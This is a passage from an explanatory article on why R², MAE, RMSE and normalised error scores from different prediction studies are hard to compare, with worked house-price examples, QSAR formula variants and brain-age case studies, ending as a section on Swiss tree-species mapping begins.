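# Comparing R², MAE and other accuracy scores across prediction studies that use different data, regions and years

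## What the scores measure and when two of them can be compared

A predictive model estimates an unknown number from known facts about a case, such as a house's sale price from its size and address, or a village's wealth from a satellite photograph. Researchers test a model on cases they didn't use to build it. They compare its predictions with the recorded outcomes and summarize the comparison as a score, most often R² or the mean absolute error (MAE). Review articles then collect scores from many studies in a table, where readers tend to look for the highest number.

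Suppose one study has an R² of 0.85 and another has 0.70, where 1 is the best possible value. The studies come from different countries and years and use different methods, so we can't tell from these scores alone whether the first method is better.

Real tables have the same problem. *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (2020) lists attempts to predict wealth from satellite images, with R² values of 0.83 for 23 African countries, 0.78 for Nigeria, 0.76 for Bangladesh, 0.75 for Rwanda and 0.66 for Africa as a whole. The 0.83 is a score for districts. A later review, *Poverty Mapping* (2026), gives both that score and a score of 0.70 for villages for what is evidently the same study, by Yeh and colleagues. With the village score, the study would rank fourth of the five instead of first.

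Two reviews report different R² values for another wealth study, by Marty and Duhaut. *Poverty Mapping* gives 0.55 for survey clusters (roughly, villages), and *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) gives 0.75. The lower figure is an average of the scores for each country. The higher one may be a single score calculated from all the countries' data pooled together, though this is a guess.

### Training sets, test sets and cross-validation

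Researchers fit a model to a training set, which is a collection of cases with known outcomes, and compute its score on a separate test set. They use separate cases because a flexible model can memorise the ones it was fitted to. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, points out that a model that merely repeated the answers it had already seen would score perfectly on them and fail on new data. This failure is called overfitting. A score computed on cases not used to fit the model is an out-of-sample score, and only out-of-sample scores are considered here.

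Setting aside a test set uses up data, so many studies use k-fold cross-validation instead. With 1,000 houses and k = 5, the researchers divide the houses into five groups, or folds, of 200. They fit the model to 800 houses, predict the remaining 200, and repeat until each fold has had its turn as the test set. Every house then has one prediction from a model that never saw it. The cross-validated mean squared error is

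MSE = (1/n) Σₖ Σ_{i in fold k} (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the actual outcome for case i, and ŷᵢ is the prediction from the model fitted without fold k. Strictly, this number describes five slightly different models, each fitted to 800 houses, and not the final one fitted to all 1,000.

### Five houses

The scores themselves need only arithmetic. Take a test set of five houses, with prices in thousands:

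| Actual price | Predicted price | Absolute error | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean price (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 220 | 20 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 250 | 240 | 10 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 300 | 310 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 350 | 330 | 20 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 400 | 390 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| **Sum** | | **70** | **1,100** | **25,000** |

MAE is the average size of the errors:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| = 70 / 5 = 14

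The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, which brings the result back to the units of the outcome:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = √(1,100 / 5) ≈ 14.8

Whether 14 is good depends on how well one could do without the model. That calls for a baseline, a simple prediction to judge the model against. Last year's price would be one. A cruder baseline is to quote the mean price, 300, for every house, which is wrong by 60 on average. R² has this crude baseline built in. It compares the model's squared error with the squared error of quoting the mean, ȳ:

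R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² = 1 − 1,100 / 25,000 = 0.956

The usual gloss is that the model "explains 95.6% of the variance". All this means is that its squared error is 4.4% of the baseline's. A model no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one goes negative: quoting 400 for every house gives an R² of −2. (Here ȳ is the mean of the test houses. Some studies use the training mean, or another formula altogether, and still print "R²".)

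MAE and R² can rank two models differently, even on the same five houses. Suppose model B is exactly right on four houses and misses the fifth by 70, while model C misses every house by 16. B has the lower MAE, 14 against 16. But R² uses squared errors, which give B's one large miss much more weight, so C has the higher R², 0.949 against 0.804. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) treats such disagreements as expected, because the scores penalize the same errors differently. Someone who can tolerate a rare large miss may reasonably prefer B.

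On a shared test set, R² and RMSE always rank models in the same order. Chicco et al. (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, explain that the bottom of the fraction, 25,000 here, is the same for every model, so the model with the smallest squared error has the highest R². Between two studies with different test sets, the bottom of the fraction also differs, so the model with the lower RMSE may not have the higher R².

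Chicco et al. recommend R² as the standard measure for regression in every field, partly because it has no units. They give the example of two mental-health studies, one predicting a depression score from 0 to 100 and the other a score from 0 to 10. An MAE of 3 would be a much larger error on the second scale than on the first, but the studies' R² values could still be compared. The scikit-learn documentation, however, warns that R² may not be meaningfully comparable across datasets, because it depends on each dataset's variance.

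The two positions can be reconciled, because dividing by the baseline's error removes the units but not the difference between the two groups of patients. If one study recruited a much more varied group, its R² will tend to be higher for that reason alone. Chicco et al. go too far when they add that an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model whatever the distribution of the outcome.

### What a score depends on

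*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the quantity that these calculations estimate as one minus a ratio of two expected squared errors on a new case. The numerator is the model's error, and the denominator is the error of a prediction that ignores all the inputs and uses the average outcome in the training data. Both are averages over all the training sets of a given size that the researchers might have drawn. R² therefore depends on the model, the number of training cases, and how inputs and outcomes are distributed in the population. A published score depends on the model, the training set, the test set and the scoring rule, so a gap between two studies' scores combines the effects of differences in all four.

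A little notation shows what is missing from the review table. Write S(method, study) for the score that a method would get with a given study's training set, test set and scoring rule. Then

S(1, A) − S(2, B) = [S(1, A) − S(2, A)] + [S(2, A) − S(2, B)]

The left side is the published gap, 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. The first bracket is the difference between the methods on the same data, which is what the reader wants to know. The second is how much higher method 2 scores in study A's circumstances than in study B's. Both brackets contain S(2, A), the score of method 2 in study A, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.88, method 2 would be the better one for study A's data, despite its published score of 0.70.

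The second bracket can be very large in practice. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) reports an R² of 0.82 for a standard model when the rows of the dataset were split at random, and 0.20 for the same model and data when all rows from one berthing were kept on the same side of the split. This example is extreme, and it involves leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model.

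*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of the two families of methods, suggests a more general pattern. It found that results still clustered strongly by paper after adjusting for the recorded features of each dataset. In almost all its analyses, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the remaining variation that lies between papers, was above 0.6. The results therefore depended on something about each paper that the usual dataset descriptions did not capture.

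### Three questions behind the comparison

People may compare two scores to learn which method is better, which outcome is easier to predict, or how accurate a model will be somewhere new, and each of these questions requires different evidence.

Deciding which of two methods is better requires training them on the same cases, testing them on the same cases and scoring them by the same rule. *Beyond Point Predictions* lists R² values of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.56 from earlier wealth-mapping papers, but says that differing datasets, inputs and assumptions make them difficult to compare. It then trains several standard models on its own dataset with its own splits, so those models' scores are the ones to use for comparing methods.

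A review can also use the comparisons made within each source study. Moreno-Foronda, Sánchez-Martínez and Pareja-Eastaway (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Advanced Models for Predicting Housing Prices*, collected 23 studies that each tried at least two models, on samples ranging from 59 to 428,000 observations. They identified the best model in each study by higher R² and lower MAE and RMSE. Random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, came first in five of the thirteen or fourteen studies that used it (the review gives both counts). Comparing models within studies is much safer than ranking R² values from Prishtina against those from Adelaide, but the tally is still rough because outperforming one model counts the same as outperforming ten.

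Scores from the same data may still not be comparable if the models were tested differently. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) ran three models for forecasting daily PM10, a measure of particles in the air, at 425 European stations and 365 American ones. They scored the models in two legitimate ways: a single split between an earlier and a later period, and a rolling scheme that refits the models as the forecast date moves forward. Switching between the two changed which model scored best at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. Small adjustments within either scheme changed it at under 5% of the European stations. A fair comparison therefore needs the same testing procedure as well as the same data, preferably a procedure that resembles the intended use.

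To compare how easy different outcomes are to predict, researchers should keep the method and the data fixed. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) applied one automated procedure to 484 outcomes at age 15, using data from birth to age 9 from a survey that follows children born in large US cities. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the procedure did no better than predicting the mean. The highest R² was 0.63, for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, and the R² for household income was 0.53.

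Because so much is constant, those differences are much better evidence about the outcomes than a table of scores from separate studies would be. But not everything is constant. For instance, outcomes recorded by interviewers came from 500 families or fewer, which may have lowered their scores.

A high R² in this setting also need not reflect a sophisticated model. The automated procedure reached 0.62 for measured height at 15. A regression on the child's sex alone reached 0.33, and adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised it to 0.62, the same as the automated procedure.

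**How accurate will a model be in a new place?** The best evidence is a test in that place or, failing that, in several places that the researchers kept out of training. Scores from the region where the model was trained can be misleading. *Poverty Mapping* lists a model of wealth in Bangladesh with an R² of 0.70 in cross-validation and 0.61 outside the country. For models of poverty in Ethiopia, Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda, it lists 0.72 to 0.78 with the countries pooled, but 0.40 to 0.54 when predicting out of country. The drop is 0.09 in the first case and roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in the second, so there is no standard amount to subtract. Anyone planning to act on the predictions will also want the MAE, because R² does not give the size of the errors in the outcome's own units.

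### The order of checks

Someone who has only the two published scores can still learn a good deal about the gap between them by asking, in this order:

1. Did both studies compute the same quantity? The label "R²" covers several formulas.
2. How much did the outcome vary in each test set?
3. Were the regions and years equally hard to predict?
4. How accurately did each study measure the outcome, and was it predicting households, villages or districts?
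5. How did the researchers divide the data, and could near-copies of test cases have been in the training set?
6. How many test cases were there, and how many models did the researchers try before choosing one to report?

The question about the formula comes first because the later answers are hard to interpret if the formulas differ. The two studies will usually differ in several ways, and there are three possible ways to correct for this: rescaling both scores against a common reference, running both methods on the same data, or, with enough studies, estimating the effect of the differences statistically.

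## Which formula produced the reported number

The R² in the five-house example compares the model's squared error with the squared error from predicting the test set's mean price for every house. Researchers also call several other quantities R². *Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015) cites a review by the statistician Kvålseth that covered eight definitions. The paper is for chemists who predict a molecule's properties from its structure. Much of the argument over these formulas has taken place in their field, called QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationships).

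The most common definitions of R² give the same number for an ordinary linear regression scored on its own training data, but they can differ a great deal on a test set.

### The squared correlation

Many papers report the square of the correlation between predicted and observed values. With m for the mean of the predictions,

r² = [Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m)]² / [Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² × Σ (ŷᵢ − m)²]

For the five houses, the squared correlation is 21,500² / (25,000 × 19,080) = 0.969, close to the R² of 0.956. If we add 50 to every prediction, the prediction for the house that sold for 200 becomes 270. The predictions still rise and fall with the prices as before, so the squared correlation stays at 0.969. But the sum of squared errors rises from 1,100 to 12,600, and R² falls to 1 − 12,600 / 25,000 = 0.496.

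An identity links the two scores. If s_y and s_ŷ are the standard deviations of the outcomes and the predictions (dividing by n), then

R² = r² − (r − s_ŷ/s_y)² − ((m − ȳ)/s_y)²

The first penalty is for predictions that vary too much or too little, and the second is for predictions that are too high or too low on average. With 50 added, R² for the houses is 0.969 − 0.012 − 0.461 = 0.496. Neither penalty can be negative, so the squared correlation is never lower than R² on the same test set.

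Li (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, simulated how much the correlation and R² can differ. When every prediction was 0.9 times the true value, the correlation was 1 and R² was 0.958. R² fell to 0.327 at 0.6 times the true value and to −1.06 at 0.3 times, while the correlation stayed at 1. In a noisier simulation, increasing the slope from 1 to 1.2 raised the correlation from 0.970 to 0.979 but lowered R² from 0.925 to 0.752.

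The two scores can also differ on real data. Alexander and colleagues predicted the melting points of 154 ionic liquids and got an R² of 0.17 and a squared correlation of 0.47. They would still report the squared correlation, under its own name, when a chemist only needs to know which molecules to try first. That seems right, but such a score shouldn't be listed in the same column as an R² from another paper.

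You can't tell which formula a paper used from the name it gives the score. Topaloglu, Kaya and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Energy Behavior of RC Shear Walls*, define their "coefficient of determination" as the squared correlation. Conversely, *Computational investigation of unsaturated ketone derivatives as MAO-B inhibitors* uses the name "squared correlation coefficient of prediction" for one minus a ratio of squared errors.

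### What goes in the denominator

The other versions all start from the model's squared error on the test set and differ in what they divide it by. QSAR papers call the main three Q²F1, Q²F2 and Q²F3:

Q²F1 = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ_train)²

Q²F2 = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ_test)²

Q²F3 = 1 − [Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n_test] / [Σ_train (yⱼ − ȳ_train)² / n_train]

Q²F2 is the R² formula used in the five-house example. Q²F1 replaces the test mean with the training mean. Q²F3 divides by the variance of the training outcomes, so the formula doesn't include the spread of the test outcomes.

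The table applies these and two rarer versions to the houses, assuming that the training houses' prices had a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 100. The model's mean squared error is 220 with the original predictions and 2,520 with 50 added to each prediction.

| Version | Baseline error, average per house | Original predictions | 50 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | none | 0.969 | 0.969 |
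| Test mean (Q²F2) | 5,000 | 0.956 | 0.496 |
| Training mean (Q²F1) | 7,500 | 0.971 | 0.664 |
| Training variance (Q²F3) | 10,000 | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| Mean of the predictions | 5,004, then 7,304 | 0.956 | 0.655 |
| Zero | 95,000 | 0.998 | 0.973 |

Q²F1 can never be lower than Q²F2, because

Σ (yᵢ − ȳ_train)² = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ_test)² + n_test (ȳ_test − ȳ_train)²

Đorđević, Binić and colleagues (2026), in *QSAR Modeling and Fragment Contribution Analysis of N-Benzyltryptamines*, report both versions and describe the one using the training mean as more stringent, but it is the less stringent of the two. The difference is small when a random split gives the training and test sets similar means, but it can be large when researchers train a model in one region and test it in another. If the training houses had averaged 500, the predictions that are 48 too high on average would score 0.944 using the training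 mean.

Q²F3 depends instead on how much the training values vary. If the training prices had a standard deviation of 50 instead of 100, Q²F3 for the same predictions on the same houses would drop from 0.748 to −0.008. Chirico, Papa and Gramatica, in *Externally Predictive QSAR Models*, simulated predictions with the wrong slope and found that Q²F3 could be higher or lower than the other two scores. One group of datasets averaged 0.42 on Q²F1 and Q²F2 but 0.60 on Q²F3, while another averaged 0.60 on Q²F1 and Q²F2 but 0.39 on Q²F3. Since 0.6 was a common pass mark for all three, the choice of formula could decide whether a model passed.

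Consonni, Ballabio and Todeschini had already warned of such contrasting results in *Evaluation of model predictive ability by external validation techniques* (2010). In *Beware of Unreliable Q2!* (2016), Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni tested five measures against four mathematical principles, and only Q²F3 satisfied all four. In *On the Misleading Use of QF32 for QSAR Model Comparison* (2018), however, Consonni, Todeschini and colleagues limited their recommendation of Q²F3 to models that share a training set. For models with different training data, they recommend only measures of error size, such as RMSE. Q²F3 is therefore a poor choice for comparing two published studies, which nearly always have different training data.

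The last two rows of the table are unusual, but both occur in practice. *Theoretical Prediction of the Complex P-Glycoprotein Substrate Efflux* prints a formula with the mean prediction in the denominator, so predictions that are far too high also inflate the baseline error. According to Alexander and colleagues, R and some versions of Excel switch to a zero baseline without warning when the user forces a regression line through the origin, and the resulting values are often close to 1 even for very poor models.

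### The mean as a rival model

Alexander and colleagues prefer the test mean because it is simple and gives the lower score. Hawinkel and colleagues use the training mean instead, because nobody knows the test mean at the time of prediction. They treat the average outcome of the training cases as a rival model.

That rival is wrong for two reasons. A new case differs from the population mean, which contributes Var(Y) to the expected squared error, and the average of n cases also differs from the population mean, which contributes Var(Y)/n. The total is Var(Y) × (n + 1)/n. Hawinkel and colleagues therefore estimate

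R² = 1 − MSE / [ (n + 1)/n × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1) ]

where the MSE comes from cross-validation on the same n cases.

If we predict the price of each of the five houses as the average price of the other four, R² should be about 0, because that prediction is the baseline. The ordinary formula gives −0.56 because the ȳ in its denominator includes the house being predicted. The corrected formula gives −0.04, which isn't exactly 0 because each average uses four houses instead of five. The correction is smaller in larger samples. With 50 cases it raises an R² of 0.50 only to 0.52, and with 1,000 it hardly matters.

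The test mean has a practical advantage for comparing two papers because it leaves out the distance between the training and test means, which has nothing to do with how well either model predicts. The training mean is more relevant to deciding whether a model is worth using at all.

### Pooling the folds or averaging them

With cross-validation, researchers can also choose between pooling the squared errors from all folds to calculate one R² and averaging the R² values from each fold. If the houses that sold for 200 and 250 are in one fold and the other three are in a second, and the predictions stay the same, the first fold has an R² of 1 − 500/1,250 = 0.60 and the second 1 − 600/5,000 = 0.88. Their average is 0.74, while the pooled R² is 0.956.

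Hawinkel and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated datasets of 20 to 100 cases with a single input. The pooled estimate was unbiased. Averaging the R² values from each fold, calculated with that fold's own variance in the denominator, gave scores that were very erratic and much too low in small samples, and some bias remained at 100 cases. The outcomes in a small fold are sometimes nearly equal, which makes the denominator tiny and the fold's R² very negative.

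When the folds are countries or regions, the gap comes from more than bias, because the pooled score also reflects how well the model distinguishes rich countries from poor ones, while the average of within-country scores doesn't. That may explain the difference between the two published scores for Marty and Duhaut's wealth study.

Software makes the choice easy to overlook. Miller (2021), in *There is a problem with using "r2" to calculate cross_val_score*, complained to scikit-learn's developers that the library's cross-validation scores didn't match an R² calculated by hand. The library scores each fold separately, so Miller had probably pooled the predictions from all folds.

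### Logged outcomes

Researchers often predict the logarithm of a skewed outcome such as income or sales, and some then calculate the score on the logs. Suppose four firms have annual sales of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Model A predicts 20, 200, 500 and 5,000, so it is wrong by a factor of two for every firm. Model B predicts 200, 300, 800 and 10,000, which is exactly right for the largest firm but wrong by a factor of 20 for the smallest. Model A has the higher R² on the logs (0.93 against 0.61), but Model B has the higher R² on the sales themselves (0.998 against 0.64).

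R² can legitimately be calculated on either the raw or the logged outcome, but the two versions measure different things, and one is a poor guide to the other. Topaloglu and colleagues predicted how much energy concrete walls absorb in earthquake tests. Over 1,000 random splits, their main method had a mean "R²" of 0.535 with the raw outcome and 0.811 with the logged one. They don't clearly state which scale they used to calculate the second figure. If it was the log scale, some of the gain may come from the change of scale. The RMSEs for their final models range from 76 to 154, which is far too large for logged values, so they probably converted those predictions back to the raw scale first.

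An error on a log scale corresponds to a ratio on the original scale. Đorđević and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.37 for the base-10 log of a measure of how tightly molecules bind to a receptor, which corresponds to a factor of 10^0.37, or about 2.3. In natural logs the RMSE would be 0.85, but R² would be the same.

### Percentage errors and normalised errors

Papers also divide MAE or RMSE by something to remove the units, and here too the names are loose. These are some of the options for the original five predictions:

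| Measure | Calculation | Five houses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | average of each absolute error ÷ that house's price | 5.1% |
| Relative MAE | MAE ÷ mean price | 4.7% |
| Relative RMSE | RMSE ÷ mean price | 4.9% |
| RMSE over the range | RMSE ÷ (highest − lowest price) | 7.4% |
| Standardised RMSE | RMSE ÷ standard deviation of prices | 21.0% |

A paper might call any of the last three a "normalised RMSE", so a study with 7% isn't necessarily more accurate than one with 21%. Topaloglu and colleagues divide by the mean prediction instead of the usual mean outcome, which makes the error look smaller for models that predict too high. If 50 is added to the prediction for every house, their formula gives 14.4% and the usual one gives 16.7%.

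MAPE counts an error of 20 twice as much for a house worth 200 as for one worth 400, and it is undefined when an outcome is zero. It can also be misread, because some papers report it as a fraction instead of a percentage. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses a "mean absolute fractional error", which is MAPE divided by 100. *Poisson Parameters of Antimicrobial Activity* lists a "percentage error" of 0.0628 beside an MAE of 0.158 and a relative error of prediction of 9.3%. These figures are consistent only if 0.0628 is a fraction, meaning 6.3%.

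### Predictions adjusted with the true outcomes

Some papers plot observed against predicted values for the test set, draw the best-fitting line and report the R² of that line. Alexander and colleagues object that this is no longer a test, because the line is a second model fitted to the test outcomes. Its R² is the squared correlation between observed and predicted values. For the houses with 50 added, the line removes nearly all of the overprediction and raises R² from 0.496 back to 0.969. Researchers can fairly make this kind of correction by estimating it on other data and applying it unchanged to the test set.

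It is much worse to adjust each prediction using that case's own outcome, as some studies that estimate age from brain scans have done. For example, a model that predicts 300 for every house has an error of 300 − y, which is an exact linear function of the true price y. Subtracting that error as a "bias correction" changes the prediction to 300 − (300 − y) = y. This raises R² from 0 to 1, even though the model still uses no information about the houses.

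### Working out which version a paper used

The methods section is the place to start, though the formula printed there may not be the one used. *SMILES-based QSAR and molecular docking studies of chalcone analogues* (Askarzade, Ahmadi and Almasirad, 2025) gives a formula for Q²F3 with test outcomes where the training outcomes belong, which may be only a misprint. Citations can also mislead. *Which performance parameters are best suited to assess the predictive ability* (Héberger, Rácz and Bajusz, 2017) credits Q²F1 to the paper that Chirico and colleagues credit for Q²F2, and vice versa. The name of the software function can be more helpful. For instance, scikit-learn's `sklearn.metrics.r2_score` gives 0 to a model that always predicts the mean of the outcomes it is scored on, so it uses the test mean. A negative score rules out the squared correlation, while an R² printed next to a fitted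 line on a scatter plot is usually a squared correlation.

The best check is to recalculate the score from the RMSE and the standard deviation (SD) of the test outcomes:

R² = 1 − RMSE² / SD²

If the paper's SD was calculated with n − 1, SD² has to be multiplied by (n − 1)/n before it is used in 1 − RMSE²/SD². Suppose a paper on the five houses reported an R² of 0.97, an RMSE of 50.2 and an SD of 70.7. The formula gives 0.496, so the 0.97 can't be an R² against the test mean. It could be a squared correlation, or an R² against a training mean that is far from the test mean. Readers can check the second possibility by adding the squared distance between the two means to SD² and recalculating. A printed R² well below the recalculated one suggests an average over folds.

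When a paper doesn't give the SD, you can rearrange the formula to estimate it: SD = RMSE / √(1 − R²). Đorđević and colleagues report R² values of 0.782, 0.724 and 0.819 with RMSEs of 0.37, 0.32 and 0.26 for three receptors. If these R² values were calculated against the test mean, the outcomes should have SDs of about 0.79, 0.61 and 0.61. The data come from an earlier publication on the same 46 compounds, so a reader can check these SDs against the published data.

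RMSE and R² can be combined only if they describe the same predictions on the same scale. Topaloglu and colleagues report the lowest RMSE from 1,000 splits but the mean R² of those splits, so these two values can't be combined.

Readers can infer more about the data when a paper reports several versions of the score. *Poisson Parameters of Antimicrobial Activity* reports 0.8436 for Q²F1, 0.8421 for Q²F2 and 0.7742 for Q²F3. If these scores follow the standard formulas, the first two imply that the training and test means were only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The ratio (1 − 0.8421) / (1 − 0.7742) = 0.70 means that the training outcomes had about 70% of the test outcomes' variance, which is why Q²F3 is lower.

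If the formula is still unclear, a cautious reader can treat the reported number as an upper limit on R² against the test mean. The squared correlation is always at least as high as that R², and so are the versions that replace the test mean in the denominator with the training mean or zero. Q²F3 and averages over folds are exceptions because they can be lower.

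## How the spread of the outcome changes R² and MAE

Two studies can use the same formula for R², make errors of the same size and still report very different values. Dividing both sums in the R² formula by the number of test cases gives

R² = 1 − MSE / Var(y)

This is the earlier check on a reported R² in another form, with Var(y), the variance of the test outcomes, in place of SD².

Suppose a model of house prices has an RMSE of 30 (in thousands) in each of two cities. Prices in the first city have an SD of 100, so R² is 1 − 900/10,000 = 0.91. Prices in the second city vary less, with an SD of 40, so R² is 1 − 900/1,600 = 0.44. The typical error is the same in both cities, but in a review table of R² values the model would seem much better in the first.

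Small differences in spread can also change R² noticeably, because R² depends on the square of the SD. If the SD halves and the errors stay the same, 1 − R² quadruples, so an R² of 0.80 becomes 0.20.

### The same relation in two populations

The cities can differ this much even if prices follow exactly the same rule in both. Suppose the price depends on floor area x and on other things that the model doesn't know about, e:

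y = a + bx + e

If e has variance σ² and is unrelated to x, the variance of prices is b²Var(x) + σ². A model that has learned a and b perfectly still misses each price by e, so its mean squared error is σ², and

R² = b²Var(x) / (b²Var(x) + σ²)

Suppose two datasets of house prices differ only in the variance of floor area, Var(x). In both, each extra square metre adds 3 thousand to the price, and the errors have an SD (σ) of 30 thousand. If floor areas have an SD of 31.8 square metres, prices have an SD of 100 thousand and R² is 0.91. If floor areas have an SD of 8.8 square metres, prices have an SD of 40 thousand and R² is 0.44.

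Statisticians call this effect range restriction. It arises whenever researchers study more uniform cases, such as only flats or only one suburb. Pooling several regions usually has the opposite effect, because differences between the regions add to the variance.

The MAE would be the same in both cities, about 24 if the errors follow a bell curve, but only because the model uses the correct rule and the leftover noise is equal. Without those conditions, the spread of prices can affect MAE too, so it isn't necessarily a safer score than R² for comparing studies. With bell-shaped prices, a baseline that predicts the mean price for every house has an MAE of about 80 in the first city and 32 in the second, although it uses no information about the houses in either. Most real models are somewhere between these extremes. When their inputs carry little information, they predict something close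 to the average, which produces smaller errors when the cases are alike. So a more uniform test set tends to make a model look worse on R² but often better on MAE.

### Predicting age from brain scans

*Mind the gap* (De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) showed both effects in models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. Researchers use the gap between estimated and actual age as a rough sign of brain health. The team used measurements such as the thickness and volume of brain regions from two British datasets. UK Biobank covers middle-aged and older people, while Cam-CAN covers nearly all of adult life. They applied the same algorithm and ten-fold cross-validation to each dataset.

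| | UK Biobank | Cam-CAN |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 37,156 | 622 |
| Age range | 45–82 | 18–87 |
| SD of age (years) | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| R² | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| RMSE (years) | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| MAE (years) | 4.1 | 7.4 |

The Cam-CAN model has a higher R² than the UK Biobank model, but also a higher MAE. De Lange and colleagues attribute the smaller errors in UK Biobank to its narrower age range, which puts participants closer to the average age, rather than to a better model.

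The house-price equation can't explain this reversal, because it keeps the error the same in both populations. But age affects the brain, not the other way round, so a different equation is more natural here. Suppose the scan provides a summary measure equal to the person's age plus noise with variance τ². The best linear prediction of age from that measure has

R² = Var(y) / (Var(y) + τ²)  and  MSE = τ² × R²

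so a wider age range raises both R² and the error, even if the scans are equally informative.

This gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference the age ranges could explain. The UK Biobank scores imply a τ of about 7.1 years. With the same τ and Cam-CAN's spread of ages, R² would be 0.87 and the RMSE 6.6 years, both higher than in UK Biobank. Cam-CAN's actual scores are worse, with an R² of 0.75 and an RMSE of 9.1 years. The Cam-CAN model therefore seems to have got less information out of the scans despite its higher R², perhaps because it was trained on so few people. The calculation assumes that scans are equally informative at every age, which is doubtful, so it can't show which model was better.

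Two datasets can differ in many ways besides age range, so de Lange and colleagues also restricted UK Biobank to progressively narrower age ranges, from 45–82 down to 65–82. They kept the number of people constant and cross-validated a new model within each range. As the range narrowed, both R² and MAE fell, as the second equation implies. The pattern was much the same with a different algorithm and at sample sizes from 451 to 18,050.

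### When the test group also has a different average

In another set of runs, the team trained one model on the full age range and tested it on progressively older groups. The table gives the average error (predicted minus actual age) they report for each test set, and the RMSE and R² implied by their means and SDs.

| Ages in the test set | SD of age | Average error | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
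| 45–82 | 7.5 | −0.1 | 5.3 | 0.50 |
| 50–82 | 7.3 | −0.3 | 5.1 | 0.50 |
| 55–82 | 6.1 | −2.0 | 5.1 | 0.30 |
| 60–82 | 4.9 | −4.0 | 6.0 | −0.50 |
| 65–82 | 3.7 | −6.4 | 7.7 | −3.43 |

R² falls because the ages vary less and because the predictions become too low on average. For the oldest group, R² would still be −0.39 if the average error were zero. RMSE falls slightly at first, then rises once the growing average error outweighs the benefit of a narrower range. De Lange and colleagues also found that MAE falls and then rises.

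Some of this deterioration may come from how the team processed the data. The mean prediction, calculated by adding each group's average error to its mean age, was about 64.2 years in all five test sets, including the one with a mean age of 70.6. The errors in the widest test set imply that predictions rose by about half a year for each year of age, so the mean prediction for the oldest group should have been about 67. The team may have centred the brain measurements separately in each test set, which would hide that a whole group had older brains. They report centring and scaling the measurements in each run, but not whether they used the training set's values for the test set. With a mean prediction of 67 and the same scatter of errors, the RMSE for the oldest group would fall from 7.7 to about 5.7 years, but R² would still be about −1.4.

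The team then kept the test set at ages 65–82 and narrowed the age range of the training set. R² rose and MAE fell as the training group came to resemble the test group. The correlation between predicted and actual age hardly changed, so the models were no better at telling older people from younger ones. Researchers can therefore get better scores just by training on people whose average age is closer to that of the test group.

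### Scores after age-bias correction

Predictions that stay close to the average make young people seem older than they are and old people seem younger. Brain-age researchers often remove this pattern before relating the age gap to health. They fit a line for predicted age as a function of actual age, then add to each prediction the person's actual age minus the line's value at that age. The correction may be reasonable for studying health, but it makes any accuracy score calculated afterwards look better than it should, as in the earlier example of adjusting house-price predictions with the true prices.

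In UK Biobank it raised R² from 0.53 to 0.76 and lowered MAE from 4.1 to 3.0 years. In Cam-CAN it raised R² from 0.75 to 0.84 and lowered MAE from 7.4 to 6.0 years. Fitting the line on separate data made almost no difference, because the formula still uses each test person's actual age.

The error that remains after correction is the scatter of the predictions around the line, so the corrected mean squared error is

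s_ŷ² × (1 − r²)

where s_ŷ is the SD of the original predictions and r is their correlation with actual age. A poor model that predicts nearly the same age for everyone has a tiny s_ŷ, and hence a tiny corrected error. De Lange and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the ages of up to 75% of the people in UK Biobank. The models with the most shuffled data had the worst original scores and improved the most after correction. Anyone comparing brain-age studies should use the uncorrected scores.

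A small MAE needs careful interpretation in studies of children. Whitmore and Beck (2025), in *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction*, note that young people's brain-age gaps are typically only weeks or months because the samples cover so few years. If the children's ages are spread evenly from 9 to 11, guessing 10 for every child gives an MAE of six months.

### Maple trees in Switzerland

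R² and MAE can also move in opposite directions when researchers test a single model on two sets of cases. In *National-scale mapping of tree species composition in Switzerland from high-resolution aerial imagery*, Zhou, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted each species' share of a forest plot, measured by trunk cross-sectional area, from aerial photographs, laser scans, satellite data and climate records. They first cross-validated the model on 3,992 sites from the national forest inventory. Then they refitted it to all those sites and tested it on 414 forest-reserve map squares that they had not used to build it.

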